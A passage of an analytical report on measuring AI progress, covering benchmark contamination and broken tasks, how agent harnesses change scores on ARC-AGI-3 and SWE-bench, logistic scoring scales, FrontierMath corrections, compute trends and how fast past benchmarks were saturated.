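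OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found the same problem with it. Leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so the errors could raise scores as well as lower them. Morph (2026), a vendor's page on coding benchmarks, reports that Scale, which runs Pro's leaderboards, released a validated set of 642 tasks in September 2026.

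Passing the tests is also easier than satisfying the software's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written repairs and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

The rise from 2% to about 75% is probably still mostly real progress. Claude 2 had very likely also seen much of this public code in training, and it did about as badly on issues from before 2023 as on later ones. The last 10 or 15 points are much less reliable.

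### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 show how much the harness can matter, even for a leading model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that designed the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

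Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. This score measures how well Astra plays when it has to manage its own memory, and is the one to compare with other models' scores.

The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long records. The score measures how well Astra plays using the memory system OpenAI designed for it. This setup is closer to what a customer can get.

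*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already explained why this makes such a difference. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played badly in the official harness, which discarded its private working after every action, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the working and compacted the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

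Extra spending does not explain Astra's higher score, since the 99.9% run cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7% run ($26,098). In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Higher reasoning effort generally helped in the Standard harness, where the score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. The exception was the "none" setting, which scored 35.2%, more than the low setting.

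Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% comes from the Standard harness, after TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the new model gained 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and changing the harness then added 37. The model's share of the total gain depends on which change is counted first, because the two effects interact. Counting the model first gives it about 60%. If the harness had changed first, Sol might have gained only about 25 points, as it did on the public games, and the model's share would be larger.

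A good harness can also make up for a weaker model. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, these results do not prove general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim they do.

### Is it the model, the harness or the spending?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from symbolic tools, meaning software that follows explicit rules, such as code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses. He was responding to alarm over METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If he is right, larger models contributed less to the gains than people assume. The gains should also be greatest in coding and maths, where formal checks apply, and would be weak evidence of progress elsewhere.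 Marcus does not estimate how much of the advance comes from these tools.

Some comparisons seem to support him. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model in more than one harness. The harness explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the model did, and in the best cases switching harnesses made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from that leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a harness made for repairing code, but 34% with a general-purpose harness.

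These gaps show that an unsuitable harness can greatly reduce performance. But Marcus's claim is about change over time, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether harnesses have improved. A fairer test holds the harness fixed while the models change. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports such a comparison for mini-SWE-agent, the harness with a single tool, which resolved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Opus 4.5. Improved tools can't explain the increase, though contamination may have inflated the second figure.

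The opposite test holds the model fixed and changes the harness. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs, because an agent's score varies even between identical runs. The table gives results for four of the models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each number is how many tasks the model solved in one run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
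|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

The differences between models are far larger than those between harnesses, and no harness is best for every model. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of these tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same set-up. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did clearly better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, apparently because that harness did not continue replies that had hit the length limit.

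Other results also suggest that the choice between harnesses of reasonable quality has little effect on performance. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and its own very simple loop with Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe with GPT-5. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, found that the harness affected quality modestly and running time substantially. The most direct evidence on change over time comes from Ben Sghaier and colleagues (cited by Liu and Han), who tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model. They found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

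Improved harnesses therefore explain little of the recent gain on coding. ARC-AGI-3 is different because the Standard harness discarded intermediate reasoning that OpenAI's models normally keep. It is unclear whether better models depend less on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. The stronger models varied less between harnesses on one measure, but not in the share of tasks that earned full marks.

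Marcus's argument about scaling is stronger. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks depends on answer checkers and test programs, which are symbolic tools in his sense, and Bengio and colleagues credit it with gains that didn't require larger training runs. Companies can also train a model inside their own harness, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest Anthropic could do with Claude Code. Skill with the tools then becomes part of the model's parameters, so it shows up as a gain from the model in a test like Liu and Han's. None of these comparisons removes the tools completely, so they can't show how much of its score a current model would keep if it had to write a single change without running it, as Claude 2 did.

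Spending is easy to overlook because headline scores often leave it out. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. But extra spending often doesn't help. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, its result barely changed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and harness and found that higher spending did not reliably bring higher scores.

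All three can change at once between two points on a frontier chart. Epoch AI maintains a widely used record of benchmark results. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and says it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. The same model can therefore score differently before and after that month.

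## How can one tell whether progress is accelerating?

Even if every model ran in the same harness on the same budget, people could look at the same chart and disagree about whether progress was accelerating, because they use "accelerating" to mean different things. The table gives three invented histories of the longest task AI can complete, measured in minutes of human work.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth in each year |
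|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gain each year | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | ×3, ×2, ×1.7 |
| Steady doubling every 7 months | 10 | 33 | 108 | 353 | ×3.3, ×3.3, ×3.3 |
| Doubling time falling from 7 months to 5.5 to 4 | 10 | 33 | 149 | 1,191 | ×3.3, ×4.5, ×8 |

AI improves quickly in every row, and the yearly gain in minutes always rises. But when the gains are 20, 30 and 40 minutes, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Growth is exponential when the doubling time is constant. A doubling time of 7 months, for example, multiplies the length by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, every year. The gains in minutes become very large even though the doubling time stays the same. If the doubling time falls to 4 months, the yearly factor rises to 2^(12/4), or 8.

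Researchers usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Steady doubling gives a straight line, and the line bends upwards only if the doubling time shortens. So "exponential" and "accelerating" mean different things on this scale, though people often treat them as the same. Telling them apart can take years. After two years, the value is 108 minutes with steady doubling and 149 minutes with a shortening doubling time, and noise in the measurements could easily hide the difference.

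### Why one benchmark cannot settle it

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which can't keep doubling. A standard formula from the theory of testing relates the score to a model's ability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp means e raised to a power. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Now let ability rise by two units at a time:

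| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 22 | 46 | 22 |

A benchmark score can seem to surge and then stall even when ability rises evenly. If the score follows a logistic curve, a small gain in ability raises it in proportion to score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and just under 0.05 at 5% or 95%. The same improvement therefore raises the score about five times as much at 50% as at 5% or 95%. A model near the bottom still fails most questions after it improves, and a model near the top has few questions left to gain.

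It is possible to undo the curve, since the formula also works in reverse:

ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

This is only as good as the formula, which works badly when benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The real maximum may be below 100%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the answer key is wrong for 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so a model that always gave the true answer would score about 93.5%.

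How close models are to a test's ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on questions that people find easy. The top five got 96 to 98% right in single attempts, but averaged 85.8% under a rule that required consistent success across four related questions. The drop is roughly what one would expect, because a model with an independent 97% chance on each question gets all four right 89% of the time.

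### FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added 50 problems, called Tier 4, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author condensed a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a program could check. The best score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese account of the benchmark's history. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

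The best score rose 43 percentage points in ten months, to 48% in May 2026, and then 50 points in four months, to 97.6% in September. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. By the reversed formula, ability rose 2.9 units in the ten months and 3.8 in the four, so the monthly rate more than tripled. This looks like strong evidence of acceleration.

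But the test changed in between. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in this tier. Up to 38% of the old set was therefore faulty. If models could earn no credit on any of those problems, the old maximum was 62%, and a score of 48% meant solving about 77% of the sound problems. On that assumption, the monthly rate rose by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3.3. The true factor is probably between the two, because models can sometimes earn credit on a faulty problem.

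Even the smaller figure depends on very few problems. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41 problems. If Astra had missed three problems instead of one, the adjusted figures would show no acceleration. In the formula, Astra's three-problem lead over Claude Fable 5, which scored 90.2%, counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 5% to 19%.

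The test conditions had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models kept reaching it, then re-ran only some recent, high-performing models.

Astra was at the top of the S-curve for Tier 4 but still at the bottom of the one for open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 each. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

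Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, show a less dramatic acceleration. Leading systems scored under 5% when it came out in March 2025. In December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on 17 November 2026, with several rivals between 91% and 95%. Scores therefore rose by at least 33 points in nine months and then by 58 in eleven. Measured in units of ability (the log-odds of a correct answer), the monthly gain rose only from about 0.27 to 0.33, so most of the apparent acceleration came from the shape of the curve relating ability to score.

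The choice of midpoint can reverse even that result. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, lists a score of 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, also from December 2025. With that model as the midpoint, the rate falls from about 0.35 to 0.27. The scores also leave out a large fall in cost. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle. The new Astra cost $0.50, according to ARC Prize results quoted in thezvi’s *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

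The task set has changed most often in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialised academic knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 3,000 questions because models had passed 90% on MMLU. The first models tested scored below 10%, partly because the organisers had removed any question that an AI answered correctly during the testing phase (Neuroscience News, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Some questions must have survived only because the models happened to miss them, so part of the first rise in scores could be due to chance rather than better models.

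Scale Labs, which helped to create the exam, then used AI search tools to find questions whose answers a model could look up. It removed them and replaced some with questions from a reserve. The version described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026) has 2,500 questions. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam among its legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, in its index. A trend line from the first scores in January 2025 to an HLE-Diamond score would therefore combine results from two different exams.

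Indices have the same problem when their tests change. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that after the index changed its tests in January 2026, the top models scored 50 or below on the new scale, though no model had become worse.

### Leaked answers and lucky records

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well from memory. Leaks tend to build up after a test appears, so later models benefit more, and their higher scores can look like progress or even acceleration.

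FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28, but Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld problems. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but only 237 of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch judged neither difference statistically significant. The samples are small, but it would be hard to attribute the model's record to contamination.

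Public tests need other safeguards. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, expects contamination of that benchmark to grow with time and proposes filtering results by the date a model's training data ends. Test-setters can also write new questions every year, as the International Mathematical Olympiad does. A Google DeepMind system scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 problems, after experts had translated them into formal language and the system had run for days. In 2025 another of the company's systems scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the human time limit. Because the questions were new, neither system could have memorised the answers, but the difficulty varies from year to year.

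A frontier chart is also biased because it keeps only the best result at each date. If ten equally good models each had an even chance of solving any of 48 problems, their scores would vary around 50% by about 7 points, but the best score would average 61%. With 40 such models, it would average about 66%. The record rises even though no model has improved, and the effect grows if companies release more models each year. Luck on this scale could bend a curve slightly, but it cannot explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

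Real tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in each of two runs, but the problems it solved were not exactly the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* puts the model's combined total at 17%, and all models together had solved 19%. On FrontierMath as a whole, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that GPT-5's combined total over 32 runs levelled off below 50%, while the total for all models and runs was 57%. "AI has solved this problem" is therefore a weaker claim than "this model solves it reliably". Epoch's statement that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem counted all models and attempts together.

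### Does capability have a unit?

General capability has no natural unit, a more basic problem that better data would not solve. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Similarly, a pupil who gets 80% in a history exam isn't twice as good at history as one who gets 40%, and nobody can say whether going from 40% to 60% takes as much improvement as going from 60% to 80%.

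The S-curve formula seems to supply a unit, but only by assumption. Write A for exp(ability) and D for exp(difficulty), and the same formula becomes:

score = A / (A + D)

With difficulty set to zero, the abilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the earlier table become values of A of about 0.05, 0.37, 2.7 and 20. Every predicted score stays the same, but ability is now multiplied by about 7.4 at each step, whereas before it rose by 2. One person could call the progress linear and another exponential, and no test result would show who was right.

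These two versions agree on when the pace changes, because a bend in one is a change of doubling time in the other. Other scales may not agree. Researchers could replace the formula with a lopsided S-curve that ranks the models in the same order and may fit the scores about as well, but a straight line on one scale could then bend on the other.

The choice of benchmarks can also create a bend. Some tests separate models more sharply than others, because their questions are closer together in difficulty. Adding a steepness k to the formula shows the effect:

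score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

If a model's ability rises from one unit below a benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it, its score goes from 27% to 73% when the steepness k is 1, but from 12% to 88% when k is 2. So progress would seem to speed up if test builders simply moved to steeper tests. Combined indices estimate a steepness for each benchmark, but they usually assume all benchmarks follow the same basic curve.

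Benchmark designers also choose tasks that current models can nearly do. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers trained reasoning models to have. An index that adds these benchmarks gives more weight to the new models' strengths, so it could rise faster even if the pace of progress at other kinds of work had not changed.

All of this casts doubt on how fast models have improved, but little on whether they have, because changing the scale doesn't change their ranking. The doubt about the rate applies equally to claims that progress is slowing.

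### Human time, and agreement between measures

The best reply is to tie the scale to something outside the tests. Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the appeal of METR's approach, which rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Easy and hard tests can then share one scale, and a new benchmark does not reset it. Two hours is twice one hour regardless of which tests exist, so a doubling time has a definite meaning.

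A doubling in task length is not necessarily a doubling in ability, since the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. If so, each doubling would be an equal step up in difficulty. But a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4 would still mean that those steps were coming faster.

The time a task takes people is also not a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI across different kinds of work. In spring 2025, the best model that METR had tested completed about half of the technical tasks that take an expert 50 minutes. Leading models failed almost all ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although people's attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes, according to figures that Margondai and colleagues cite. A trend measured in hours of software work therefore cannot be extended to visual puzzles or nursing without other evidence.

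Agreement between measures can provide some of that evidence. If several measures with different tasks and scales start rising faster at about the same time, a fault in any one scale is less likely to be the explanation. But the measures have to be reasonably independent, and many of them share tasks. For example, FrontierMath counts towards Epoch's combined index, so a jump in FrontierMath scores helps to raise the index.

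Suppose two indices each average ten benchmarks, five of which appear in both, and every benchmark has an independent error of the same size. The errors of the two indices have a correlation of 0.5, so together the indices provide only as much information as about 1.3 independent ones. If they shared eight benchmarks, that number would fall to about 1.1.

The calculation assumes that the indices' errors are related only through shared tasks. This is generous, because two indices with no task in common can still consist mostly of maths and code, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Both indices would then rise faster than ability at other work, and a third index of the same kind would have the same error.

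## Was progress slower before ChatGPT?

No single scale of capability covers both traditional and generative AI, so nobody can directly compare the pace of progress before ChatGPT with the pace since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that two systems can share a scale only if they have been tested on some of the same benchmarks or are linked by a chain of other systems with benchmarks in common. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, can't process the text of a law exam. Epoch AI fits its combined index to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, but those benchmarks only go back to 2023.

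The remaining evidence is indirect, mainly the growth in training compute and the time AI took to match people on each benchmark.

### Training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. The first three rows of the table give its results, and the last row gives the current estimate from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

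| Systems | Period | Doubling time in months (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | ×1.5 |
| Milestone systems, without the very largest | 2010–2022 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | ×4.3 |
| The very largest | 2015–2022 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | ×2.3 |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) | ×5 |

The clearest change came around 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. From 2010 to 2022, compute for typical systems doubled every 5.7 months. That is within the range of Epoch's latest estimate for frontier language models, so compute for typical systems was growing about as fast then as frontier compute is now.

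The third row seems to show slower growth, with compute doubling every 9.9 months rather than every 5.2. But it covers only 16 models, which Sevilla and colleagues picked partly by intuition, and they were not confident that these models formed a separate trend. The choice of dividing point also affects whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. By Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, compute grew 5.8-fold a year from AlexNet to GPT-3 and 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, xAI's model from July 2025. Dividing the period at GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, instead gives growth of 4.6-fold a year before and 7.5-fold a year after.

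Compute began growing faster around 2010 mostly because researchers began spending more. Before then, it grew roughly in line with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers were presumably spending similar amounts and getting better chips. According to Epoch, chips now give 49% more computing per dollar each year, close to the ×1.5 in the first row, while the cost of training rises 3.5-fold. Together, these increase compute about 5.2-fold a year.

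If every tenfold increase in compute raised AI's capability by the same amount, AI would have gained one such step every six years before 2010 and one every 19 months afterwards, with little change since ChatGPT. But equal increases in compute often don't bring equal gains in capability. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that less than two years later DeepSeek-R1 outperformed PhD-level experts, although it had reportedly used about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. Better training methods can raise capability even when compute falls, so a chart of compute could miss a speed-up completely.

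### How long benchmarks lasted

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, wrote that machine learning models had once taken decades to pass human scores on a benchmark and now routinely did so within a few years. Their chart became a popular illustration of accelerating progress. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and others, gives the formula that puts every benchmark on the same axis:

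scaled score = (score − human score) / |first score − human score|

Each benchmark therefore starts at −1 and reaches human level at 0. For example, on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) gives an average score of 70.0 at launch, 83.9 in May 2019 and 87.1 for people. The scaled score in May 2019 was (83.9 − 87.1) / (87.1 − 70.0), or −0.19.

The AI researcher Reshmi Ghosh has listed approximate times from release to human level. The table puts them in order of release.

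| Benchmark | Task | Released | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | 1998 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Recognising objects in photographs | 2010 | 3 |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | 2016 | 2 |
| GLUE | Nine language tasks | 2018 | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | 2019 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 2020 | 4 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems in words | 2021 | 2 |
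| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 2023 | 1 |

The three years for ImageNet seem to run from AlexNet in 2012. Counted from the first contest in 2010, it took five.

Benchmark lifespans did get much shorter, but nearly all of the shortening happened before ChatGPT. SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE lasted 1.6 years on average, and the three later benchmarks lasted 2.3 years. The small differences mean little, since Contextual AI reports that SuperGLUE lasted less time than GLUE, while Ghosh's figures show the opposite.

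A table of finished benchmarks also makes recent benchmarks look shorter-lived than they are, because it can include them only if AI matched people on them quickly. If AI needed ten years to match people on a test from 2023, the test could not appear in the table until 2033. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted 27 benchmarks on which some model had reached 80% and 25 on which none had, and nearly all of the 25 unfinished ones were recent.

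### Were later benchmarks easier to overtake?

Models may also reach human level on a benchmark quickly because they were already close to it when the benchmark came out. Kiela's chart doesn't show this, because every benchmark starts at −1 regardless of the size of the initial gap. The S-curve formula for test scores converts scores into units of ability (log-odds), which allows a rough comparison of the gaps.

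In the first ImageNet contest, the best system got 71.8% of the images right, against 94.9% for a person, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AI closed this gap of 2.0 units in five years, or 0.4 units a year. GLUE's gap was 1.1 units, and AI closed it in 1.2 years, or 0.9 units a year. The smaller gap explains part of why AI caught up sooner on GLUE, but AI still seems to have moved about twice as fast there as on ImageNet.

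Progress on GPQA, a test released after ChatGPT, can be compared with earlier progress on GLUE. When GPQA came out in late 2023, the best model scored 39% and experts scored 65%. Margondai and colleagues report that frontier models passed the experts within roughly a year. That is a gain of 1.1 units in a year, barely faster than on GLUE five years earlier. Correcting both tests for lucky guesses would widen the difference somewhat, but rounding in the dates could easily account for it.

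Models start far from the goal on the newest benchmarks because designers now deliberately choose tasks that current models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark starts. Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, would go further and write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 started below 5% and have since risen by about 3.6 units a year, four times the rate on GLUE. This is the best hint in the benchmark record that progress has been faster since ChatGPT, but it is only a hint, because scores rise steeply when a test's puzzles are similar in difficulty, and ARC-AGI-2 is one of the tests that models happened to master.

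Extra effort is another possible explanation for short lives. If it were the main one, popular benchmarks should wear out sooner than obscure ones of the same age. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 language benchmarks with an index of how hard it is to tell the top five models apart:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

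An index value near 1 means the differences are well within the margin of error. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the benchmarks, a level the researchers call high saturation. Once they adjusted for a benchmark's age, neither its citations nor its appearances in AI companies' reports predicted saturation.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index adjusts for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had only about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 86%, saturation is 0.79. With all 1,000 questions counted, it would be 0.0005, in the lowest of the study's five categories. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The result on popularity depends more on the ranking than on the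 categories, so it is probably more reliable than the count. But popularity is a poor measure of effort, because a company that trains one general model can raise scores on benchmarks that none of its staff has worked on. Spending on training also rose enormously across the field.

"Human level" also means something different in each row of the table. ImageNet's human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person who looked at 500 practice images and then labelled 1,500 more, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls it "a very rough baseline". GLUE's human score comes from non-experts who had seen brief instructions and 20 examples per task, whereas GPQA's comes from specialists. Models would probably have taken longer to match better-prepared people on GLUE.

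Models that outscored people on a test did not necessarily match them at the skill, either. Kiela and colleagues describe models that scored over 90% on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but the same kind of model could not get above 50% on the later rounds of a test written to fool such models.

### ImageNet, 2010–2017

ImageNet shows how uneven progress could be within traditional AI. Each system in the contest suggested five labels for a photograph, from 1,000 categories, and made an error if none of the five was right. These are the winning error rates:

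| Year | Error rate | Fall in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 (ResNet) | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 2017 (SENet) | 2.3% | 0.7 | 23% |

AlexNet's result also appears as 15.3%, for instance on AI Impacts' wiki. That figure belongs to a version with extra training data.

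Measured in percentage points, the error rate fell by far the most in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the 2012 result was three years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend was linear in the error rate, four years if it was linear in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it was linear in 1 divided by the error rate. There had been only two earlier contests, so the trend is based on a single year's improvement and nobody can say which of the three versions is right.

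The last column of the table, however, shows that researchers removed a larger share of the remaining errors in 2014 and 2015 than AlexNet had in 2012. AlexNet began four years of fast progress, in which other teams built deeper networks along the same lines. ResNet had up to 152 layers. Networks that deep had been hard to train, and ResNet got around the problem with connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Training ResNet took about 21 times as much compute as training AlexNet, by Epoch's estimates.

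The best score kept rising in most years after that, as *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) describes, but there was less and less room for improvement. On a stricter measure, which counts only the first label, the best system reached 91% in 2021 and improved by just 0.1 percentage points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. Most of the other benchmarks Stanford tracked that year also barely changed. Taken alone, these results would suggest that AI stalled in the year ChatGPT came out.

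ImageNet's sudden jump was not unusual. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found several patterns of progress on individual benchmarks, including unforeseen bursts. Rapid recent gains on a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that generative AI brought a new kind of progress.

### One model, many tasks

The strongest case for a real change is based on the range of tasks a single system can do, which a chart of one task cannot show. After AlexNet, neural networks soon took over speech recognition and translation too, but each task had its own system.

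Suppose AI improves by five points a year on each of ten tasks. In 2014, that might have taken ten teams with ten systems. Today, one company could achieve it with one model. The ten curves would look the same in both cases, so they wouldn't show that one training run had replaced ten. The general model may also improve at other tasks that nobody has thought to test.

Epoch's list of models reflects the change. It gives AlexNet's domain as vision, and GPT-4o's as language, vision, speech and audio. Test conditions also became harder, because from GPT-3 onwards researchers often gave models only a few examples or none. Contextual AI thinks this made the curves for later benchmarks slightly less steep. If benchmarks lasted equally long before and after GPT-3, that would therefore suggest that the later models had improved more.

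But this change from one task to many began before ChatGPT, with GPT-2 and GPT-3. It can happen only once for any given set of tasks, so it does not by itself imply that later progress on each task will be faster. The breadth also has limits, as Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

### What can be said about 2012–2022?

Progress was not slow in the decade before ChatGPT. Compute was already growing at roughly its present rate, image recognition went from poor to better than the human baseline in five years, and by 2019 new language benchmarks typically stayed useful for only a year or two. This evidence does not show a change of pace in November 2022.

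This evidence also does not show that the pace stayed the same. Gains on ImageNet and GPQA have no common unit, and counting how long benchmarks lasted cannot provide one. Researchers could test a translation system from 2014 and a current model on the same new texts, but this would measure progress only in translation. Measurement of general capability effectively starts in 2023, with tests that have been run on many different models.

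## What do combined benchmark scores show?

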